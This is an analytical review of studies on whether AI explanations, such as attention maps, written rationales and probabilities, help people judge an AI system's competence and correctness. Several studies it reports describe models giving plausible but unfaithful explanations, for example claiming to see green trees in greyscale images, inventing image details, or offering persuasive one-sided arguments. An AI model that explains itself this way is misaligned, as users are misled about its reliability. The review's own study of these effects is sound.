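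The gain for SOBERT is also large partly because its baseline was low. Without maps, SOBERT's users reached only 0.611, compared with 0.757 for SVQA's users. Measured from 0.757, the 0.921 reached by the group with SOBERT's maps would be a gain of about 0.16, half as large. The baseline may be low because SOBERT's order is hard to learn from its answers alone, in which case the maps helped users overcome that difficulty. It may also be low because of which ten people happened to be in the group.

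People who saw maps also rated how much each map helped them understand the system's performance. This made them think about that performance 100 times before they saw an answer, which the other groups did not have to do. A fairer comparison would have asked the groups without maps to predict or rate the system's performance at the same point in each trial.

Alipour and colleagues attribute the better result with SOBERT partly to its use of objects and BERT, which they think made its maps more informative. But the participants who saw SOBERT's maps also saw answers from a more accurate model, with different probabilities and mistakes. To separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the model, researchers would have to show different maps with the same answers.

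In the dissertation, Alipour suggests that lay users may also take a scattered map as a sign of low competence and a smooth one as a sign of high competence. Each person saw only one model, so they couldn't compare the two styles directly, but they could compare that model's maps across question types. Their helpfulness ratings, given before they saw the answers, hint that they did. With SVQA, they rated 17% of the maps for count questions as unhelpful, compared with 8% for action questions. With SOBERT, the figures were 7% and 3%. In both cases, people rated maps as unhelpful about twice as often on the model's weakest question type as on its strongest. This difference could have helped them to rank counting last, although they may simply have noticed that a coloured patch over some zebras doesn't show how many the system counted.

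A user can rank the question types perfectly and still badly misjudge a model's accuracy, as in the earlier example of two people with the same ranking. SOBERT and SVQA have the same order of strengths, but SOBERT counts correctly 60% of the time and SVQA only 46%. A person who would get half of the counts right unaided should follow SOBERT's counts and ignore SVQA's, but couldn't learn this from the ranking alone.

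A later study by some of the same researchers makes it less likely that the maps helped people spot individual mistakes. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, which tested a system closely resembling SOBERT, people predicted the system's correctness no better with attention maps than without. The researchers compared the system's maps with records of where people look when answering the same questions, and found an average rank correlation of 0.32 when the system was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. The maps therefore gave users almost no sign that a particular answer was wrong. They could still have helped with the ranking if they looked different for counting than for other types of question.

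The same researchers improved people's predictions by adding an "error map", which highlights the parts of the image likely to make the system fail. They trained a second network to predict when the system would fail, and coloured the regions that contributed most to that prediction. With error maps and attention maps trained to resemble human attention, people's predictions of whether the system would answer correctly were right 60% of the time, up from 57% with no maps. Most of the gain came from questions that the system got wrong, where people's accuracy rose from 49% to 55%.

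## Explanations from a system that could not see colour

Users of Alipour's attention maps had to work out what a coloured patch showed about counting or colour. A written explanation seems more useful because it can name the colours, shapes and objects behind an answer. Sieker and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice a defect in a system. They secretly gave VQA systems greyscale images while showing participants the same images in colour.

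### How the experiment worked

The researchers used computer-drawn scenes of three to ten simple objects and photographs of everyday scenes. They took answers from NLX-GPT for both kinds of image, from Uni-NLX for the drawn scenes, and from PJ-X for the photographs. All three models had been trained on colour images, so the greyscale input imitated a camera that had stopped recording colour.

Sieker and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly from the colour image and wrongly from the greyscale one, so that they could attribute each mistake to the missing colour. They chose 128 items, half showing an answer based on the colour image and half an answer based on the greyscale image.

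Eighty people saw only the AI's answers, and another 80 also saw written explanations. For each of 32 items, each person said whether the answer was right, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the AI recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

A wrong answer alone doesn't show what went wrong, so the researchers expected people without explanations to rate the system lower on everything. They expected people with explanations to see that colour was the problem and to rate the system lower mainly on colour.

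| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Without explanations, people rate every ability lower for greyscale input than for colour input | Correct |
| With explanations, greyscale input lowers the ratings for colour and overall competence, but affects the other abilities less | Wrong: all the ratings fell |
| Without explanations, people rate all abilities about equally for greyscale input | Wrong: they rated colour lower than the others |
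| With explanations, people rate colour below the other abilities for greyscale input | Weakly supported: the differences were small, and they also appeared without explanations |
| For greyscale input, explanations raise the rating for overall competence but not the one for colour | Half right: both rose |

Explanations raised the greyscale rating for overall competence from 1.71 to 2.05 and the rating for colour from 1.74 to 2.20, averaged over the four combinations of model and image type. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs.

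Explanations did not have this effect when the answers were right, so that conclusion is too broad. For colour input, none of the four ability ratings differed significantly between the two groups, and the average for overall competence fell from 4.48 to 4.29. Much of that fall came from PJ-X, whose rating dropped from 4.50 to 3.71. Participants also thought its explanations matched the images less well than the other models' did. Ratings for right answers were already near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise. But the difference in rated competence between right and wrong answers still shrank, from about 2.8 points to 2.2.

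Explanations did not make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Participants judged 88% of the greyscale answers to be wrong when they saw no explanations, and 90% when they did. They could see the picture, so they could check the system's answer without its explanation.

### Green trees and dry grass

One photograph came with the question "What season is it?" NLX-GPT answered "summer" for the colour image and explained that the grass was green and the trees were casting shadows. For the greyscale image it answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

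The greyscale image contained no green. Sieker and colleagues think that models guess colours from the question or the context, and green is a good guess for a tree. A participant who sees green trees in the photograph therefore has some reason to think that the system recognises colours. To that participant, the system's mistake seems to be about the grass, or about what trees look like in autumn. The missing colour may well be the cause, since green grass and dry grass can look alike in grey, but nothing in the explanation suggests this. The remark about the trees is plausible but not faithful, because it presents a guess as something the system saw.

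The defect was easier to spot in a drawn scene. The question was whether there were more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. With greyscale input, NLX-GPT answered "yes" and mentioned a large yellow shiny cylinder, probably taking the colour from the question. Participants could see that the picture contained no such object. The explanation also listed three metal objects, so its count contradicted the answer.

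Participants often noticed that the greyscale explanations didn't match the images. The median rating for how well they matched was 1 out of 5 for every model, while the median for fluency was 4. Participants still rated the systems' ability higher than people who saw no explanation did, so the higher ratings don't mean that they believed what they read.

A common automatic check would have missed the problem. It scores explanations by their similarity to the reference explanations supplied with each set of images and questions. The scores for colour and greyscale input differed by at most 0.02 on every model, although participants thought the explanations for colour input matched the images far better.

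Newer models can also describe things they haven't seen. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models on questions about images without giving them the images. In their reasoning, the models often described an image that would have justified their answer. *MIRAGE* reports no noticeable difference between these descriptions and ones based on real images. Even when an answer was correct, the reasoning could rest on details the model had made up. A user without the image would have little chance of telling from the text that the model hadn't seen it.

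### Rating everything higher, or telling abilities apart

An explanation can raise all of a user's ratings of the system's abilities, and it can also change the gap between the rating for the weak ability and the others. Higher ratings for every ability do not help the user learn that colour is the weak one, just as following the AI more often on both types of case gained nothing in the earlier example.

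Sieker and colleagues published average ratings for each ability, which let us calculate the gap. In this table, "other abilities" is the average for shape, material and scene, all for greyscale input. Each cell gives the rating without explanations, then with them.

| Images and model | Colour | Other abilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn, NLX-GPT | 1.69 → 1.93 | 2.00 → 2.73 | 0.31 → 0.80 |
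| Drawn, Uni-NLX | 1.84 → 2.27 | 2.19 → 2.77 | 0.35 → 0.50 |
| Photographs, NLX-GPT | 1.73 → 2.36 | 1.94 → 2.44 | 0.21 → 0.08 |
| Photographs, PJ-X | 1.71 → 2.25 | 1.88 → 2.36 | 0.17 → 0.11 |

The level rose in every row. The gap widened for the drawn scenes, especially with NLX-GPT, and narrowed slightly for the photographs. With explanations, people even rated NLX-GPT's colour recognition on photographs (2.36) above its recognition of materials (2.32) and its understanding of the scene (2.29). Sieker and colleagues did not test whether explanations changed the gap, so these differences come only from comparing their averages, and the small ones could easily be chance.

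The wording of the questions is a likely reason for the contrast. Of the 64 questions about drawn scenes, 59 mentioned colour, compared with three of the 64 about photographs. An explanation of an answer about a yellow cylinder is likely to include a claim about colour that a participant can check. An explanation of an answer about a photograph may not mention colour, or may include a safe guess such as green trees. The wording may also explain why people who saw no explanations still rated colour lowest on the drawn scenes, since the system had just got a question about colour wrong.

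Part of the wider gap could come from the rating scale. Without explanations, many ratings were already at 1, the lowest possible, so the ratings for different abilities couldn't differ much. Ratings that rise above 1 have more room to differ. But the scale can't fully explain the wider gap, because ratings for the photographs also rose and their gap got smaller.

The higher ratings for shape, material and scene may have been more accurate. Removing colour from an image leaves the outlines and positions of its objects, so these systems could probably still recognise many shapes. An explanation that correctly mentioned a metal cube gave people some evidence of this, which a wrong "yes" alone did not. The rise in the colour rating is harder to justify, because the systems received images without colour.

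The reported p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for colour, overstate how certain the rise is. The size of the test statistics shows that the researchers treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave about 16 greyscale ratings for each ability. The rise is probably still real, because it is nearly half a point between two groups of 80 people.

### What participants had no chance to learn

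To learn that a system is bad at colour in particular, people need to see it do other things well. A system that had lost its colour input would still get some questions about shape and position right, and the contrast with its answers about colour would reveal the defect. Sieker and colleagues removed this contrast by choosing only greyscale answers that were wrong.

They also mixed all the models, both kinds of image, and colour and greyscale input within each session, but told participants they were assessing "an AI system". Half of the answers came from systems that could see colour, so the AI would have seemed to recognise colours on one item and fail on the next. On average, each person saw only four greyscale answers from any one combination of model and image type. The researchers mixed the settings to stop people from getting used to any one of them, but people learn a system's weak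 spot by getting used to a pattern, as players of the assembly-line game did.

Participants also gave the AI a new rating after each item, while they could still see its answer. Their ratings therefore reflect what they concluded from one answer, whereas Alipour's participants ranked question types over 100 trials with the same model.

Before rating the system's abilities, the group with explanations had the extra task of rating how fluent each explanation was and how well it fitted the answer and the image. Having just judged the text to be fluent, they may have rated the system more generously. A third group that saw the explanations but did not rate them would have shown whether this mattered.

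### Accepting more answers, or only the right ones

The same distinction applies when people judge whether a system's answers are right. An explanation may make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, or it may help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school, expecting them to understand the explanations but be unable to solve most of the problems. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that generates a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

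There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different text alongside the answer.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

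Palod and colleagues' figures don't support the sharp contrast they draw between kinds of explanation. They conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer really helped people to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided arguments merely persuaded them. But the argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones, though it raised both. People who saw the trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments stand out mainly because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when a wrong answer does serious harm.

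Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the 15-point difference between the trace and no text in the last column could be chance. The study also measured whether people accepted individual answers, and did not compare their opinions of the model's physics and its chemistry.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to faithfulness. In 83% of cases, they said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But a different model had written that argument after seeing R1's answer, so it could not have been a record of how R1 reached that answer.

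### Newer studies of perceived competence

Explanations can also change what people do without changing how competent they think a system is. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to judge six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score from 0 to 100%, then gave their own score. The algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. The researchers based the accurate scores on the judgements of six graduate students in organisational psychology.

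Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one case, an applicant had an above-average grade and fluent English, but the chart showed both as disadvantages. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have found the mistake.

The charts did not help people find it. Participants with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those without, although the effect was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between having a chart and distance from the wrong scores. The charts made no difference when the scores were accurate. People with charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58 for those without. After each set of three applicants, they rated its competence practically the same as everyone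 else did.

This is the reverse of the greyscale-image result, where explanations raised ability ratings but did not make people accept more wrong answers. One likely reason is that anyone can check whether a picture contains a yellow cylinder, whereas judging an applicant's suitability is subjective, so people have more reason to rely on the algorithm's number. If Hunsicker and colleagues had measured only perceived competence, they would have concluded that the charts did no harm.

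Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, also found no effect on perceived competence. They showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant either only summarised the post or also tagged its topics and checked its facts. For about half the participants, it also displayed a short explanation of its output. The explanation had no detectable effect on how intelligent people thought the assistant was (a standardised effect of −0.02, p = 0.77) or on their trust in its ability (0.03, p = 0.60). A quarter of the people shown the explanation later said there hadn't been one, so it may have been too easy to overlook. Mao and colleagues had also checked the outputs for accuracy, and in Sieker's study, too, explanations did not significantly raise ratings of ability when the answers were right.

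In another experiment, explanations did raise ratings of an AI that gave advice. Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026), in *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, asked 397 people in the UK to describe their ideal partner for two tasks by dividing 100 points among competence, trustworthiness, sociability and attractiveness. One task was solving problems, and the other was sending money to a partner who might not return it. After a first attempt, participants got help from an AI and could change how they had divided the points. One group received a recommended division, another received the recommendation with an explanation, and the third received a "knowledge nudge", which was information about the traits that mattered for the task, without any numbers.

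| Type of help | Perceived intellectual ability (1–7) | Perceived social ability (1–7) | Relied on the AI in the problem-solving task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 5.19 | 4.38 | 27% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 5.61 | 4.92 | 33% |
| Knowledge nudge | 5.84 | 5.00 | 44% |

The type of help significantly affected both ability ratings. It also affected reliance in the problem-solving task, but not in the money task. The reliance figure for the nudge is hard to compare with the other two. People given recommendations counted as relying on the AI if their final numbers were very close to its numbers. The nudge had no numbers, so the researchers checked whether people had ranked the traits in the order it suggested, which may be easier to satisfy.

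Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues did not vary the quality of the advice, so their study can't show whether the higher ratings were more accurate. It does suggest that people's ratings of different abilities tend to move together. Across participants, perceived intellectual and social ability correlated at about 0.76. Perceived intellectual ability and trust correlated above 0.9, so the researchers dropped trust from their main analysis. Adding an explanation raised ratings of social ability by 0.54 points and of intellectual ability by 0.42, although the AI had only explained how to divide 100 points among four traits.

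## Explanations in visual puzzles and in verbal reasoning

The studies of greyscale images and job applicants suggest that it matters whether people can check an AI's answer. If so, the value of an explanation should depend on the task. Two groups of researchers tested written explanations on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and got different results.

### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

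Many early experiments used an AI that was much more accurate than its users, so users would have become more accurate even by agreeing with it blindly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) avoided this by choosing items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone.

They ran three tasks with 1,626 online workers. In two, participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84%. In the third, they answered 20 LSAT questions with four options each, and the AI was right on 65%. One group worked without the AI, and another saw its recommendation and its confidence. The other groups also saw explanations, either for the AI's answer alone or for its two most likely answers. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the LSAT questions.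 Each condition had about 100 people.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, while the AI alone scored 84%. People scored 88% when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer. No kind of explanation significantly improved people's scores on any of the three tasks, compared with showing just the recommendation and confidence.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because people agreed with it more in both cases. On book reviews, however, explanations helped a little even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books themselves and so learned to be wary of it.

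The researchers also tried "adaptive" explanations. When the AI's confidence was high, participants saw reasons only for its answer, and when it was low, they also saw reasons for the runner-up. People agreed less often with the low-confidence recommendations, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. This may be because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the low-confidence half, even though that half contained seven of its eight mistakes. Someone who became equally wary of all 25 would reject more right answers than wrong ones. The confidence score also showed everyone which half contained most of the mistakes, so the explanations could add little.

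The researchers found no automatic method that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions. One of the researchers instead condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style. So when the AI was wrong, participants read a person's argument for a wrong answer. Only 2% of the LSAT participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

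### Visual puzzles, one step at a time

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared LSAT questions with RAVEN puzzles, which resemble a common type of intelligence-test question. Each puzzle has eight panels of shapes that follow hidden rules, and the solver picks the missing ninth panel from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat-map from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. The researchers made the heat-maps by blacking out small patches of each panel and recording how much DCNet's output changed.

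| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer significantly raised participants' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation significantly raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The rise in confidence was only 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and some of it may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time. No group saw the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so it is unclear how much.

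Cohen and colleagues also analyzed 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Their percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of these (52%) and wrong on 98, although they had told participants that it was about 76% accurate. These figures are compatible because an AI is more likely to be wrong when someone disagrees with it. After seeing the AI's answer, participants were right 65% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. After seeing the explanation, they were right 62% and 34% of the time. So the explanations did not noticeably mislead people, but they didn't help them spot the AI's mistakes either. Participants who were least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident.

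Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some of these puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its instructions. This made it harder for users to see that Claude was weak at counting, a weakness they might otherwise have learned to recognise.

### Written reasons or probabilities

In the second experiment, the researchers split 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave everyone ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten. One group had no AI and got 24.6% right. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat-map, or the probability that the AI gave to each of the eight options. These groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

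The researchers also measured error recovery, which means rejecting a wrong AI answer and giving the right one. People shown written explanations did this 16.2% of the time (13 of 80), and people shown probabilities did it 37.5% of the time (30 of 80), but the difference across the four groups fell just short of significance (p = .055). People shown written explanations, however, followed right AI answers more often (84.2% versus 75.8%). Overall accuracy was therefore 57.0% with written explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

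Even if the gap in error recovery is real, the written explanations may not have caused it. The written explanations came with Claude's answers, and the probabilities came with DCNet's. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that each model would have six right and four wrong answers. Claude may have made its mistakes on puzzles that people also find harder.

A list of probabilities can also help people solve a puzzle after they reject the AI's answer, because they can try the option with the second-highest probability next. People working alone solved only a quarter of the puzzles, so this could improve their results without making them much better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

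Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the participants who saw probabilities would have been if DCNet's answer had replaced theirs whenever the probabilities of its top two options differed by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. All of that gain would have come from right answers that participants had rejected, since the rule would have accepted 95.0% of DCNet's right answers. Error recovery would have fallen slightly, to 31.2%.

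### The LSAT result

In the third experiment, 80 people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5, a newer language model, supplied the answers, again with six right and four wrong. One group saw explanations from ChatGPT-5, and another saw the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had prepared.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
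|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to score above 60%, the score from always following the AI. They led people who saw only the answer by 24 points, of which 16 came from following the AI more often when it was right and 8 from correcting it more often when it was wrong. If the explanations had only made people agree with the AI more, they would have followed more of its right answers but corrected fewer of its wrong ones, as happened on Bansal's LSAT questions.

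The expert explanations produced no clear benefit, as in Bansal's study. The probabilities were not much use either. According to Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not that answer was right. The researchers had also simply asked ChatGPT-5 to write down these probabilities, whereas DCNet's came from its internal scores.

### Can readers check the argument?

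The LSAT result was probably good because readers can check a verbal argument against the question. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI answers whether there is a way through and draws a line from entrance to exit as its explanation. Finding a path takes a long search, but following a drawn one takes seconds, so a person can quickly accept answers with a valid path and spend their effort on the rest. The check can only confirm that a way through exists, because a line that runs through a wall does not rule out another path. By contrast, highlighted words in a film review show what influenced the AI but can't settle whether the review is positive overall.

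Fok and Weld sort 29 earlier tests by this rule. In all five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Among the other 24, this happened in only three, including Bansal's reviews and LSAT questions, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. A stronger test would have people rate how easy the explanations are to check before anyone knows whether they help.

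They classify Bansal's LSAT explanations as not verifiable, yet ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions seem to have helped, perhaps because of their content. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each of the four options related to the argument, and they showed the output unedited. Participants therefore probably saw a comment on every option, including the right one when the AI had chosen wrongly. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude only for the logic behind its best choice.

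Another of Fok and Weld's examples suggests that this could matter a great deal. In it, a person has to decide which of a maze's three exits is closest. Fok and Weld predict that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to find the other two paths. Showing all three would help, because the person could compare them. Answering an LSAT question also means choosing the best of several options. In Palod's study, arguments for and against an answer worked in a similar way, and people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

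Cohen and colleagues did not measure how easily people could check the explanations or whether they tried to, so the data don't show whether checking caused the different results. Readers can also check text about a visual puzzle, for example by counting the shapes in a row to see whether the stated rule holds. The puzzle and LSAT experiments also differed in the language model and in what the researchers asked it to explain, so the kind of task is only one possible cause. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would need to use the same model on both tasks and vary whether it explains one option or all of them.

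A person who can check every answer can use an AI well without knowing where it is competent. Fok and Weld argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness, but only for single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time. Participants in Bansal's and Cohen's studies were not asked which kinds of question the AI was good at. The RAVEN puzzles come in seven layouts, such as a single shape or a grid of nine, which would have been natural subdomains, but Cohen and colleagues do not report how much people relied on the AI for each layout.

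### How firm the LSAT result is

With 20 people per group and ten questions each, the advantage in accuracy is large enough to take seriously. The evidence on error recovery is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic, 22.30, for differences in accuracy and in error recovery on the LSAT. Two measures would hardly ever give the same value, so one of the figures is probably a copying mistake.

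The value fits accuracy, because the pairwise differences in accuracy that Cohen and colleagues report should give a statistic between 22 and 24, assuming the other three groups scored about the same. The missing test is therefore probably the one for error recovery. The raw numbers give a rough idea of its likely result. People with ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 for people who saw only the answer, and that difference is unlikely to be chance alone. People with expert explanations corrected 29, and the gap between 38 and 29 could easily be chance.

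The study's conclusions have also changed. Cohen and colleagues first called the paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and argued that written explanations make people more confident in AI and more reliant on it without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. That version described written explanations as doing worse than probabilities on the visual puzzles. The current version, subtitled "Different Strategies for Different Tasks", states that these differences were not significant.

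The newer conclusion is better supported. The "paradox" rested mainly on the small rise in confidence in the first experiment, and the LSAT result went against it. The earlier version also recommended the rule that overruled some participants as a promising way to divide decisions between people and AI. The current version treats the rule as a benchmark, because no new group of people worked with it.

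In the earlier version, Cohen and colleagues attributed the contrast between the tasks to working memory. On this view, readers have to turn a sentence about a puzzle back into a picture, whereas an LSAT explanation is already in the same form as the question. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure mental effort, and the results would be the same if people found the text easier to check in one task than in the other.

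### Results across many experiments

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find at most a small average benefit from explanations. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured effects in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Including explanations with the AI's answers made no significant difference to either figure, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to give explanations less attention.

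*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) measured the effect of explanations more directly, using data from about 7,700 people to compare groups that saw an AI's answer and an explanation with groups that saw only the answer. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. On Bansal's beer reviews, where scores had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, that would be less than half a percentage point. When Haag excluded studies with a high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

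He found no significant differences between types of explanation, and suggests that their effect depends on how well they fit the task. His analysis did not measure that fit. It covered only explanations that show which inputs mattered, give similar examples, or describe what would have changed the answer, so it provides little evidence about written arguments like ChatGPT-5's.

Feedback may partly explain why results vary. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they had both, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the range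 of uncertainty included no benefit. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and none of them compared the same task with and without it.

These figures measure how well people and AI did together, not what the explanations contributed. In Bansal's beer-review task, people who had explanations and feedback did better than they or the AI could alone, but people who had feedback and a confidence score but no explanations did just as well. Berger and colleagues say that experiments need to vary feedback directly before anyone can draw causal conclusions.

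The most favourable pooled result for explanations comes from studies of newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Compared with working alone, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations (p = .002). This fits the LSAT result, and the language models in these studies may well write more useful explanations than older systems could.

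However, the gain is measured against people who had no AI, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answers. Experiments with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

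## Whether an explanation helps people predict the system's next answers

An explanation that lets someone check an answer may be all they need for that answer. To learn where the system is competent, they also have to draw conclusions about cases they haven't seen. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A system's competence in a subdomain is how often it is right across many cases, most of which the user has yet to meet.
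2. An explanation is about one answer.
3. It can therefore teach the user about the subdomain only if they can use it to predict something about other cases.
4. The prediction makes their beliefs more accurate only if the system really does behave that way.

An explanation can fail at either of the last two steps. It may be so specific to one picture that it implies nothing about the next, or its implications for other pictures may be wrong.

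The argument could apply to predicting either whether the system will be right or what it will answer. Alipour's participants may have ranked counting last because the attention maps for counting questions looked poor. If so, they would expect more wrong counts but wouldn't know what number the system would give next. Researchers who study written explanations more often test whether people can predict the system's answer.

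### Counterfactual simulatability

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model will answer related questions, known as counterfactuals. The researchers compare those inferences with the model's actual answers.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader then predicts its answers to the same question about sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats. The explanation implies "yes" for the three birds and nothing for bats, so the bat question is not counted. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows but "no" for penguins and ostriches, precision is one third.

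Generality measures how varied those remaining questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

One way to measure similarity is to ignore common words such as "can" and divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain together. "Penguins fly" and "sparrows fly" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. The other two pairs also have a similarity of 1/3, so generality is 2/3.

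The model in this example is right about every bird, but a reader who believed its explanation would expect it to get penguins and ostriches wrong, and so would underestimate how well it answers questions about birds.

GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, GPT-4 answered "no".

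Chen and colleagues mostly used yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Precision, the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. Whether a model gave its reasons before or after its answer made little difference.

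These scores don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without seeing them. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, a reader who knew the facts and expected the models to be right would have predicted about 76% of their answers correctly, not far below the average precision of 80%. The explanations did affect people's inferences, though. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

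Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible explanations were (how factually correct and logically coherent) and compared four explanations of each question. Plausibility was almost uncorrelated with precision, with a correlation of 0.012 by one measure and 0.021 by another. The researchers conclude that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

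The true correlation may be somewhat higher. A typical explanation had only about six usable related questions out of ten, so each precision score was rough, and random error pulls a correlation towards zero. But a strong link would probably still have been visible.

### Newer language models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained why. Other language models then predicted its decision about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it, a comparison the earlier research lacked. Most of the descriptions in the study came from real records, and the two in each pair differed in at most two details.

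The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or a normalised gain of 35%. Across the 18 models, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

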